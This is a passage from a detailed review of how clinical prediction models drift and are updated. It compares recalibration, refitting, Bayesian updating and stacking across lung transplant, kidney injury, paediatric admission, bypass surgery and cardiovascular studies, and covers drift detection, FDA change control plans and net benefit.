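| Refitting | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| **Longer window, quarterly updates** | | | | |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
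| Refitting | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The last column separates the effect of update frequency from the effect of sample size. Updating every two years and updating every quarter on the latest two years of data both use about 480 deaths each time, but quarterly updating gave better calibration. Refitting every two years gave a slope of 0.57 and a Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic of 77, compared with 0.76 and 25 for refitting every quarter. When only the intercept was updated, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic was 70 for updates every two years and 29 for quarterly updates.

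Recalibrating on a single quarter of data worked well, but adding older data did no harm and brought the calibration slope closer to 1. This was probably because mortality changed slowly. After an abrupt change in mortality, a two-year window would mix patients from before and after the change, so the correction would be too small for two years.

Refitting performed worse than recalibration at first and matched it as the data grew, but never did better. Recalibration is also more practical when several hospitals contribute data, because they need to share only each patient's predicted risk and outcome, not the full record.

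### What closed testing chose

| Choice | Every quarter | Every 2 quarters | Every 4 quarters | Every 8 quarters | Every quarter, 2-quarter window | Every quarter, 4-quarter window | Every quarter, 8-quarter window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 12 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Intercept update | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Logistic recalibration | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
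| Refitting | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Closed testing made half as many quarterly updates as the fixed schedules. Its poor slope of 0.12 probably comes from the five refits, each based on about 60 deaths. Because each update builds on the last, a bad refit stays in use until a later update replaces it. The procedure's best slopes, 0.75 and 0.77, support this explanation because they came from the two settings in which it never refitted, updating every two quarters and using a two-quarter window.

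These results come from one dataset and one weak model, and Schnellinger and colleagues warn that the intercept update may not perform best where the effects of risk factors change along with the event rate. They also did not test Bayesian updating.

### Kidney injury: stable ranking, drifting calibration

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common in hospital patients. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, used national data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to track the performance of seven kinds of regression and machine-learning models over time. The models predicted either kidney injury in hospital or death within 30 days of admission. The kidney injury models, which also appear in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), were developed on data from admissions in 2003.

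All seven models kept their ranking ability but lost calibration. They increasingly overpredicted as kidney injury became less common, and the regression models drifted more than the random forests and neural networks. Because of this difference, a fixed yearly update could come too late for one model and be unnecessary for another.

### Detecting drift and choosing an update

Davis's doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, develops an alternative. The method includes a calibration curve revised after each new outcome, a detector that raises an alert when calibration worsens, and a test used to recommend an update.

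The curve changes by online gradient descent, which moves it a small step towards each new observation. In a simplified version, the curve is a single constant a that the system adds to the predicted log-odds, and each patient changes it by

new a = a + 0.01 × (y − p′)

where y is 1 if the patient had a kidney injury and 0 if not, and p′ is the predicted risk after adding a. If p′ is 10%, an injury raises a by 0.009 and a patient without one lowers it by 0.001. When 10% of such patients really are injured, the steps cancel out on average. If the true rate falls to 7%, a starts to drop by about 0.0003 per patient and settles near −0.39, the difference in log-odds between 7% and 10%. Davis's curves are more flexible and can show an error at high risks that is absent at low ones.

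The detector keeps a window of recent patients and records how far each patient's predicted risk was from the current curve. It repeatedly divides the window into an older and a newer part and compares their average errors. If the newer average is higher by more than chance would explain, the detector raises an alert and discards the older part. The remaining patients are the suggested data for the update, and in simulations most of them came from after the drift began. The window grows while calibration is stable and shrinks after a change, so there is no need to choose its length in advance.

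The last step compares the possible updates, from simple recalibration to refitting, and selects the simplest one that performs about as well as the more complex ones. Closed testing has the same aim but relies on likelihoods, so it suits regression models. Davis's test also works for random forests, which have no coefficients to compare. With small updating sets, Davis's test tends to select simpler updates than later results justify. The lung transplant data suggest that choosing too simple an update is safer than refitting too readily.

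An abstract in Physician's Weekly describes two other ways to detect a change, which the researchers tested on simulated data based on deaths after lung transplants. The first refits the model on recent patients and compares the new coefficients with the originals. The second estimates the calibration intercept and slope on recent patients. The second method needs data on fewer deaths but can miss changes that cancel each other out, as they did in the childhood fever score.

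### Monitoring a score used after cardiac catheterisation

In cardiac catheterisation, doctors pass a thin tube into the heart or its arteries and inject contrast dye, which can damage the kidneys. A Veterans Affairs model predicts this damage. Davis's group tested it on 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019, the six years after it was developed, and compared the original model with two strategies for updating it.

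| | Updates in six years | Observed-to-expected ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) |
| Annual retraining | 5 retrainings | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |
| Surveillance | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) |

Surveillance gave better calibration with fewer updates, but the reason is unclear from this design because the strategies differed in more than timing. As Elayan and colleagues point out, annual retraining built a new model from the previous year's data alone, while surveillance could choose among types of update and draw on earlier periods. A yearly model is always somewhat out of date when the event rate is falling, which may explain why annual retraining still overpredicted by about 6%. Errors in opposite directions in different years can also cancel out in a ratio for the whole period.

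The Veterans Affairs system uses such a model to compare its 18 regions. For this comparison, whether the model was updated mattered more than how. With the original model, most regions appeared to have fewer kidney injuries than expected. After either kind of updating, 16 regions performed as expected and two performed increasingly worse, a decline the original model did not show.

Hospital teams act on these figures. *Machine learning aids injury prevention in cardiac cath labs* (VUMC News, 2023) describes a trial among veterans' hospitals in which a dashboard used a kidney injury prediction algorithm to show teams their outcomes. The rate of kidney injury was 13% at centres that had only coaching or only virtual learning, and 8% at those that combined virtual learning with the dashboard. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the estimated reduction was 46%. The trial did not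 test updating the dashboard's model, but a dashboard that makes nearly every region look good would give teams less reason to change anything.

### A children's emergency department where the ranking worsened

A model's ranking of patients by risk does not always hold over time. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, studied 409,307 emergency department visits at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model predicts at triage, before a doctor has seen the child, whether the child will need a hospital bed. It combines several machine-learning models, some of which also use the nurse's written notes. Adding up the predicted probabilities gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need that day.

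Williams and colleagues simulated five years of use with nine retraining schedules and one model that never changed. The static model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its average daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, more than a quarter of the roughly 38 children admitted each day. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and the bed error improved from 2.5 to 1.8.

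| Retraining | Mean AUC over five years | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing, though one retraining took only about five minutes. The errors in the bed forecasts look too small. Even if every child's admission probability were exactly right, chance alone should make a forecast for about 187 visits a day miss by three or four beds on average, because each child is either admitted or not. The calculation may have averaged the errors over each week first. The comparison between schedules still holds if the errors were calculated the same way for every schedule.

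The Perth study differs from the kidney and lung studies mainly in what had drifted. In the veterans' hospitals the event rate fell while the models kept ranking patients well, so adjusting the overall level of predicted risk could fix most of the problem. In Perth the relationships between the predictors and admission changed, and recalibration can't restore a ranking that worsens for this reason. From January 2022, when Western Australia had its largest numbers of COVID-19 cases, triage priority, the presenting complaint, repeat visits and the part of the department where staff placed the child no longer predicted admission in the same way. The patients had also changed so much that a classifier could tell visits in 2022 to 2024 from those in the first year with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

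Perth also had far more data. It admitted over 1,100 children a month, while the lung transplant registry recorded 60 deaths a quarter, so frequent retraining in Perth carried little risk of overfitting.

Williams and colleagues did not test a static model with a regularly updated constant. Most of the growth in bed error came from predicting too few admissions, and recalibration would probably have removed much of that with very little work. The only benefit that clearly required retraining was the difference in AUC, about 0.04 by 2024.

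### False alarms

Monitoring a score means testing it repeatedly, which makes false alarms likely. Suppose a hospital checks calibration every quarter with a test at the 5% level. Even if the score never drifts, the chance of at least one false alarm in six years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Testing at about the 0.2% level lowers that chance to 5% but delays the detection of real changes. If the fall in lung transplant mortality from 17.8% to 13.2% had happened all at once, a test on one quarter's data would have detected it about 73% of the time at the 5% level and only about 30% of the time at the 0.2% level. The average wait for an alert would rise from one or two quarters to more than three.

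Lu, Lu and colleagues prove that a detection threshold that adapts over time can outperform any single fixed threshold. Their result is about machine learning in general, and a hospital would still have to decide how harmful a late alert is compared with a false one.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the update that follows it. When no update is needed, re-estimating the constant from 100 deaths changes predictions slightly, but refitting the model on the same data can make them much worse. A hospital may therefore not need a detector for the simplest corrections. In the lung transplant data, changing the constant every quarter without any test did better than testing first. Detection is more valuable when the possible response is a refit, or when each change means retraining staff or reprogramming a records system.

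Some alerts correctly detect a change that makes no difference to care. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals. The AUC was stable for all three. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and net benefit did not change significantly at the risk thresholds that mattered. That is weak reassurance because the conditions affected only 1 to 2% of patients, but it shows why it is worth checking whether a shift affects decisions before replacing the model.

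### Delayed outcomes

The lung transplant simulation used outcome data before they would have been available. It updated the model on patients from the first quarter of 2010 and applied it to patients from the second. In practice, the one-year outcomes of the first group would not have been complete until the end of March 2011, so the update would have come a year later. If mortality fell steadily, at the average pace between the two periods, this delay would have left the constant about 0.08 too high, enough to turn a true risk of 13.2% into a prediction of 14.1%. This error is small because the drift is slow, and a sudden change would cause a larger error. Schnellinger and colleagues call for prospective studies with different delays between prediction and outcome.

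Longer delays are common. Tanner (2024) updated a model for five-year survival with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Updating the model, either whenever new data arrived or only in response to a problem, gave better results than leaving it alone.

Hospitals face the wait for outcomes again when they retrain. They can use the new version without testing it on later patients, or run it silently beside the old one until the outcomes are known. Monitoring the inputs can help in the meantime, since it needs no outcomes. In *Validation is not enough*, missing and late input data often increased before calibration worsened. But a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the predictions are now too high or too low, so it can prompt an investigation but doesn't show how to correct the model.

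### US rules on planned changes

Some prediction software counts as a medical device in the United States, and its manufacturer needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Frequent updating would be impractical if every quarterly update needed a new application, so the FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) summarises the December 2024 guidance. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August.

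A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For a kidney injury model, the plan might allow a new constant every quarter, estimated from at least 100 events, if the observed-to-expected ratio on later patients stays within set limits. Changes that the plan covers need no new application, but others still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

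A fixed schedule of recalibrations is easier to describe in such a plan than surveillance, because nobody knows in advance when surveillance will raise an alert or whether the alert will lead to recalibration or refitting. The manufacturer would presumably have to specify the detection rule, every permitted type of update and the test that each new version must pass. Schnellinger and colleagues suggest that closed testing could have an advantage where regulators must approve each update, because it leads to fewer updates. A plan that covers routine recalibration in advance would remove much of that advantage.

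The guidance is for manufacturers, but many hospitals build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt change control plans, as described in RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. More American guidance may follow, since AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

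## Six methods compared on the same British bypass patients

Most of the studies so far tested one or two families of correction, each on its own patients. If stacking works for thrombosis and an intercept update works for lung transplants, the difference could be due to the patients rather than the methods. Su and colleagues tested all three families on one dataset, the national audit of adult heart surgery in Britain and Ireland. It included 127,946 patients who had coronary bypass surgery, alone or with another heart operation, between April 2007 and March 2012. They updated the models on the earliest 85,297 patients, about 2,280 of whom died, and validated them on the remaining 42,649, about 1,150 of whom died.

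Su and colleagues started with the logistic EuroSCORE, which predicted 6.16% mortality in the updating data, and EuroSCORE II, which predicted 2.94%. Actual mortality was 2.67%. They applied four methods to each score separately (an intercept update, logistic recalibration, refitting and monthly Bayesian updating) and combined the scores with two more (model averaging and stacked regression). The table shows the results in the validation patients.

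| Score and method | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic EuroSCORE** | 0.8194 | −1.061 | 0.973 |
| Intercept update | 0.8194 | −0.067 | 0.985 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.8194 | −0.059 | 1.001 |
| Refitting | 0.8293 | −0.035 | 1.003 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.8293 | −0.052 | 1.005 |
| **EuroSCORE II** | 0.8279 | −0.204 | 1.009 |
| Intercept update | 0.8279 | −0.095 | 1.008 |
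| Logistic recalibration | 0.8279 | −0.107 | 0.994 |
| Refitting | 0.8344 | −0.109 | 0.996 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.8345 | −0.107 | 0.999 |
| **Both scores combined** | | | |
| Averaging with equal weights | 0.8289 | −0.091 | 1.003 |
| Stacked regression | 0.8297 | −0.099 | 0.996 |

### The logistic EuroSCORE

Most of the improvement came from changing the constant, which cut the score's predicted odds of death from nearly three times too high to about 7% too high. Logistic recalibration added almost nothing. Refitting and Bayesian updating also improved the ranking of patients. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, they put ten more in the right order. The old score then ranked patients about as well as EuroSCORE II did without an update.

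Refitting and Bayesian updating gave the same AUC because, with a forgetting factor of 0.99, they used nearly the same evidence. Su and colleagues froze the Bayesian model and tested it on the next 22 months of patients. A hospital would have kept updating it every month, so the comparison left out the method's main advantage.

### EuroSCORE II

Su and colleagues found little or no improvement in EuroSCORE II beyond the intercept update. This holds for calibration, which was very slightly worse after refitting. The AUC rose by 0.0065, a small gain and about two-thirds of the also small gain for the older score.

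There was so little to correct because EuroSCORE II was developed on data collected between May and July 2010, just as the updating period ended. On average, the updating patients had surgery earlier than the patients used to develop the score. The test therefore shows how to adapt a European score to British patients, but not how to correct an outdated one. The development data also included British patients, and a few of them may appear in the first two months of the validation set, though probably too few to matter.

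Every version of EuroSCORE II still gave odds of death about 10% too high in the validation patients. The likely cause is drift during the study. Between 2007–08 and 2011–12, EuroSCORE II's average predicted risk rose from 2.93% to 3.26% but actual mortality hardly changed, so patients with a given score were becoming less likely to die. The middle of the validation period was about two and a half years after the middle of the updating period, so a constant estimated on all the updating data was already out of date. An estimate from the last year of those data alone, with roughly 700 deaths, might have done better.

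### Combining the two scores

Model averaging gave the logistic EuroSCORE a weight of 5.2 × 10⁻⁷¹ and EuroSCORE II practically all the rest. Because both scores had received the same one-number update, the ratio of their weights corresponds to a difference in log-likelihood of 162, or only 0.0019 per patient. The two best thrombosis scores differed by three times as much per patient, but the bypass registry had 83 times as many patients, so its weights were far more unequal.

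Su and colleagues regarded this as choosing one model rather than combining two, and also tried giving each score a weight of one half. The averaging row in the table shows that version.

Stacked regression gave EuroSCORE II a weight of 0.90 and the logistic EuroSCORE 0.18. Dong, Sinha and colleagues list the coefficients of both scores in *Cardiac surgery risk prediction using ensemble machine learning*. Chronic lung disease has a coefficient of 0.49 in the logistic EuroSCORE and 0.19 in EuroSCORE II, so the stacked score gives it 0.18 × 0.49 + 0.90 × 0.19, or 0.26. A hole in the heart wall after a heart attack has a coefficient of 1.46 in the logistic EuroSCORE and none in EuroSCORE II, whose developers had too few cases to estimate one. In the stacked score it also gets 0.26, so it multiplies a patient's odds of death by 1.3 instead of 4.3. Its coefficient shrank because it appears only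 in the score with the low weight, not because the registry data showed that it had become less dangerous.

Combining the scores raised the AUC of EuroSCORE II by 0.001 to 0.002, less than refitting it did. That fits the simulations of Martin and colleagues, in which stacking lost its advantage in large samples. The updating set here was almost four times the size of the set used to develop EuroSCORE II.

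### What the slope column hides

All twelve slopes lie between 0.97 and 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1, but they don't measure the spread of the predictions alone, because Su and colleagues estimated the slope with the intercept held at its earlier value. This is why an intercept update, which can't change the spread, moved the slope of the logistic EuroSCORE from 0.973 to 0.985.

With the intercept fixed, the line pivots around log-odds of 0, a predicted risk of 50%. Nearly all bypass patients are far below that, so changing the slope moves almost every patient's predicted risk in the same direction. A slope of 0.9, for example, would raise a predicted risk of 2.7% to 3.8% and predict far too many deaths. The fitted slope therefore stays close to 1 even when the spread of predicted risks is wrong.

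The published standard errors allow a rough conversion to the usual slope, which is estimated together with the intercept. This slope is about 0.93 for the logistic EuroSCORE, both before and after the intercept update, and about 1.05 for EuroSCORE II. With a slope of 0.93, a patient whose updated risk is 30% would have an actual risk of about 26%. The study's calibration plots also show that the remaining errors were mainly at high predicted risks for every method. The decision to operate is hardest for these patients, and an intercept and a slope describe them poorly because they are few.

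### A favourable test for refitting

With about 76 deaths for each coefficient, refitting carried almost no risk of overfitting. The 43 hospitals in the registry averaged 53 deaths each in the three years of updating data, fewer than two per coefficient. A hospital that refitted EuroSCORE II on its own patients could expect a much worse result, like the one Siregar and colleagues found in small groups of Dutch patients. Su and colleagues advise caution with small datasets, and suggest shrinking the new coefficients towards the old ones according to the relative sizes of the two datasets.

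The validation was also an easy test, because the patients came from the same hospitals and had surgery immediately after the updating period. The results therefore don't show how long any of the corrections would last or whether they would work in a hospital outside the registry.

About 13,600 patients (11%) had at least one missing value, and Su and colleagues filled each gap once. Researchers usually fill each gap several times with different plausible values, so that the results reflect the uncertainty about the missing data. The confidence intervals are therefore a little too narrow. The findings probably don't depend on this, because an analysis of patients with complete records gave similar results.

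Su and colleagues conclude that no single strategy did well enough to be used exclusively. The table supports this, at least for a dataset this large, where the differences between the updated versions of a score are tiny. They also recommend updating existing scores instead of developing new ones, but their comparison does not test this, because even refitting, the closest method to developing a new model, kept the EuroSCORE's risk factors and logistic formula.

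### Machine learning on the same registry

Dong and colleagues did try other kinds of model, on 647,726 operations from the same registry between 1996 and 2019. They did this because they judged that records from before 2012 were missing too many of the EuroSCORE II risk factors to fit that score, although Su and colleagues had fitted it to operations from as early as 2007.

They therefore trained one model on the logistic EuroSCORE's risk factors, using operations from 1996 to 2016, and another on the EuroSCORE II risk factors, using operations from 2012 to 2016. They combined the two predictions by taking their geometric mean. If one model gives a patient a risk of 2% and the other 8%, the combined risk is √(2 × 8), or 4%. They did this with each of six algorithms and tested the pairs on 69,891 operations from 2017 to 2019. Two of the algorithms, random forest and XGBoost, build many decision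 trees. A random forest averages the trees' predictions, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Combined models | AUC | Average calibration error | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.832 | 0.007 | 0.725 |
| Random forest | 0.832 | 0.006 | 0.723 |
| All except Bayesian updating | 0.832 | 0.017 | 0.720 |
| Logistic regression | 0.826 | 0.004 | 0.719 |
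| Neural network | 0.824 | 0.004 | 0.718 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.820 | 0.065 | 0.694 |
| Support vector machine | 0.825 | 0.202 | 0.608 |

The overall measure is the geometric mean of five others, including AUC, calibration error and net benefit. Dong and colleagues conclude that machine-learning ensembles significantly outperform dynamic model averaging. Most of the ensembles did, but so did ordinary logistic regression, and the support vector machine was worse than Bayesian updating. XGBoost's AUC was 0.006 higher than logistic regression's, and logistic regression was slightly better calibrated.

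The method Dong and colleagues call dynamic model averaging is also much simpler than that of McCormick and colleagues. The coefficients changed at most twice, once on the data up to 2011 and once on the data from 2012 to 2016, with no forgetting. The two models always had equal weights.

The poor result for Bayesian updating is surprising. Without forgetting, it should give nearly the same answer as logistic regression on the pooled data, because the starting coefficients hardly matter with hundreds of thousands of patients. Yet its predictions were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, in a registry where about 3% of patients died. The error probably comes from how the researchers ran the method. They estimated the coefficients by random simulation and kept only about 240 draws, which may be too few for the simulation to settle. The study is therefore weak evidence against Bayesian updating.

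Its significance tests don't help much either. Dong and colleagues resampled the test patients 1,000 times and report confidence intervals of about ±0.0003 for the AUC. Su and colleagues, with a test set more than half as large, report intervals of about ±0.011. The narrow intervals measure how precisely the 1,000 resamples estimate the average, and drawing more resamples would narrow them further. The standard deviation between resamples was 0.005 for the overall measure, about the size of the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression. The gap may still be real, because both models were tested on the same patients.

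The older records added very little. A combination of five algorithms that used only the EuroSCORE II risk factors and the 2012–2016 operations had an AUC of 0.8305. Adding the five models trained on the older risk factors, with another 420,639 operations, raised it to 0.8314. Stacking the logistic EuroSCORE onto EuroSCORE II had raised the AUC by about the same amount.

### Later comparisons

Later studies have compared only some of the methods. Neither Siregar and colleagues nor *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* included combined models, and Martin and colleagues left out dynamic updating. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues reviewed 70 methodological papers published up to January 2022 and found that guidance was still lacking for meta-models, dynamic updating and machine-learning models.

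*Dynamic updating* simulated a new treatment spreading through the population over a year, and the choice of method mattered more there than it did for British bypass patients. Without updating, a survival model had calibration intercepts between −0.58 and −1.18. Recalibrating every quarter brought the intercepts to between −0.25 and −0.33, and refitting or Bayesian updating brought them within 0.02 of zero, because these methods could add the treatment to the model. In simulations where nothing changed, all the updated models were slightly worse calibrated than the original.

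In the application to COVID-19 deaths, the first Bayesian update lowered the C-index to 0.76, while the other methods had 0.92 or 0.93. The researchers attribute the drop to the starting values, which came from a model with different assumptions about how risk varies over time. A single Bayesian update on a million records took 12 to 24 hours.

No method is best in every case, so a registry could try several at each update and use the data to choose between them. Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, propose a rule for this. A new version replaces the current one only if it is better on at least one measure and not worse on any other by more than a margin fixed in advance. They also use methods such as cross-validation to correct for a model's better performance on the data used to update it.

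In their illustration the margin is 0.01 for both the C-index and the calibration intercept. A registry applying that rule to the table of British results would refit the logistic EuroSCORE, because refitting improved on the intercept update on both measures. It would not refit EuroSCORE II, because the AUC rose by 0.0065 but the intercept moved 0.014 further from zero. With a margin of 0.02 it would refit both. A difference of 0.014 in the intercept changes a predicted risk of 10% by about a tenth of a percentage point, so a registry should choose its margins by the size of error that would affect a patient's treatment.

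## 104 cardiovascular models: whether recalibration improves decisions

When doctors treat patients above a fixed risk threshold, recalibration changes a patient's treatment only if it moves their predicted risk across that threshold. Recalibration can therefore improve every probability in a hospital without changing anyone's treatment, or change the treatment of hundreds of people through a small shift. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center in Boston tested 104 published cardiovascular models before and after recalibration using net benefit, which measures the effect on treatment decisions.

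### Net benefit and the treatment threshold

For n patients and a treatment threshold t,

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

True positives are patients at or above the threshold t who would have the event without treatment, and false positives are patients at or above it who would not. Net benefit is 0 if nobody is treated and π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) if everybody is, where π is the share of patients who would have the event without treatment. A score is worth using for a decision only if its net benefit is higher than both.

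The threshold comes from weighing the benefit of treatment against its harm. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and a harm C to one who would not. A patient with risk p can expect to gain p × B and lose (1 − p) × C. The threshold is the risk at which these are equal, so that p/(1 − p) = C/B. A threshold of 10% means that helping one patient who needs treatment is worth nine unneeded treatments. In 2013 American guidelines recommended statins above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%, which implies a benefit about 12 times the harm, as Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) note in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. If nobody has weighed a treatment's harms and benefits, the threshold is arbitrary, and so is the net benefit calculated from it.

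### Worse than treating nobody

Suppose a score gives 200 of 1,000 patients a risk of 12% when their true risk is 5%. It gives the other 800 a risk of 4% when their true risk is 1.6%. With a threshold of 10%, doctors treat the 200, of whom 10 would have had the event and 190 would not:

10/1,000 − 190/1,000 × 0.10/0.90 = 0.010 − 0.021 = −0.011

Ten patients benefit, but the harm to the other 190 is equivalent to the benefit to about 21. Treating nobody would have been better, even though the score correctly puts the 200 at higher risk than the 800. An intercept update subtracts about 0.95 from everyone's log-odds, which corrects the predicted risks to 5% for the 200 and 1.6% for the 800. Nobody then reaches the treatment threshold, so recalibration removes the harm without producing any benefit, and the net benefit rises to 0.

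Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula so that a clinic can see the problem directly in its records:

net benefit = (share of patients treated)/(1 − t) × (event rate among them − t)

Here that is 0.2/0.9 × (0.05 − 0.10), again −0.011. A score beats treating nobody only if the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody only if the rate among those it leaves out is below the threshold.

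A model that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everyone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 8% and a true risk of 15%, while the other 700 are well above the 10% treatment threshold. Leaving the 300 untreated misses 45 patients who needed treatment and spares 255 who did not. At this threshold, sparing those 255 is worth only as much as treating about 28 patients who need it, so the net benefit is 0.017 lower than if doctors had treated everyone.

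### Recalibration as a change of cut-off

Logistic recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it affects treatment in the same way as moving the cut-off. In the first example, the patients with a corrected risk above 10% are the same ones whose old score was above 22%. The ranking therefore limits what recalibration can achieve. Mishra and colleagues prove that a score has the highest net benefit any recalibration can give it if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold, so errors elsewhere on the scale do not affect that decision.

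Standard logistic recalibration fits all patients at once, so it can leave an error at the threshold to fit the rest of the scale better. Mishra and colleagues propose two alternatives. One gives more weight to patients with risks near the threshold, and the other chooses the constant and multiplier under a constraint that keeps net benefit as high as possible. They tested both on the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American score used with the 7.5% threshold, in part of a multi-ethnic American cohort. Both gave a higher estimated net benefit than the standard method. The weighted method makes less use of patients far from the threshold, so its estimates are less precise. Patients far from the threshold may also get less accurate probabilities.

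Miscalibration matters less for choosing between two scores. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration lowered the net benefit of each score but hardly changed the difference between scores with similar calibration errors. A hospital could therefore pick the better of two outdated scores and still do worse than if it used no score.

### How the 104 models performed

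The Tufts group keeps a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models. According to its report *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, 58% had never been tested on outside patients, and 86% had no information about their calibration in such patients. The logistic EuroSCORE was tested most often, 94 times, and its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90.

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, themselves tested models from this registry on new patients from 17 clinical trials whose records are open to researchers. They considered 674 models, published between 1990 and 2015, for people without cardiovascular disease, people with a heart attack or threatened heart attack, and people with heart failure. Most could not be tested, usually because the trials had not recorded a variable the model needs.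 The remaining 104 gave 158 pairs of a model and a trial.

The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original patients to 0.64 in the trials. Trial patients are harder to rank because they resemble one another, so Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUC each model would have had in the trials if its predictions were right. The median was 0.68. They attribute about half of the loss to the similarity of the patients and half to errors in the models.

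The median calibration slope was 0.64 across the 132 pairs where it could be checked, so the predictions were much too extreme. The typical gap between predicted and observed risk was about half the event rate, or five percentage points if 10% of patients have the event. Slopes were better when the trial patients resembled the patients used to develop the model in clinically important ways (0.77, against 0.59 when they did not).

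### Harm before and after updating

Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of the better of two defaults, treating everyone or treating no one. They tested thresholds from half to twice the event rate. The table shows the share of the 132 pairs in which the model was harmful.

| Version of the model | Threshold at half the event rate | Threshold at the event rate | Threshold at twice the event rate | Anywhere in the range |
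|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Intercept update | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Logistic recalibration | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| Refitting | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The zeros in the third column are less impressive than they look. When the threshold equals the event rate, net benefit equals the event rate multiplied by the difference between the share of patients with the event whom doctors treat and the share of patients without it whom they treat. Once an intercept update has centred the predictions on the event rate, almost any score that ranks patients better than chance has a positive net benefit at this threshold.

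At thresholds away from the event rate, the spread of the predictions matters more, and correcting the slope removed much more harm than correcting the intercept. The effect of updating the intercept alone differed among the three patient groups. For heart attack models, the median slope was 0.84, and an intercept update removed about 60% of the calibration error and nearly all the harm at the three thresholds. For long-term heart failure models, the median slope was 0.46, and the intercept update removed only 23% of the error. Most of the harm remained until the researchers also corrected the slope.

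These figures probably overstate the benefit of updating, because Gulati and colleagues measured net benefit in the same trial patients they used to fit each update. This favours refitting most, because it adjusts the most parameters. Its small advantage over logistic recalibration in the last column could easily disappear in new patients.

The definition of harm, however, is strict. A model counts as harmful if it does even slightly worse than a default strategy at a single threshold in the range, including one that no doctor uses. The researchers chose the thresholds from the event rates, without considering any particular treatment, and they acknowledge that their approach may be too pessimistic. The trials are also old, and their patients are not typical of those in ordinary practice.

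Gulati and colleagues advise using a model with ordinary performance only for decisions whose threshold is near the average risk, particularly if nobody can update the model. When the threshold is near the average, the right choice for a typical patient is unclear, so even a rough estimate can help. A model must perform much better to find the few patients who can safely go without a treatment that helps most people, or the few who need one that most people should avoid.

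The guideline scores in use today are newer than the models in the Tufts study but share some of their problems. Kastrati and colleagues found that PREVENT, SCORE2 and QRISK3 all overestimated risk in UK Biobank and had an AUC of only 0.68 to 0.69 in men. In the Tufts study, 97% of the models with an AUC below 0.7 were harmful at some decision threshold in the range. The comparison is loose, because trial patients are more alike than Biobank volunteers.

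### Well calibrated and no use

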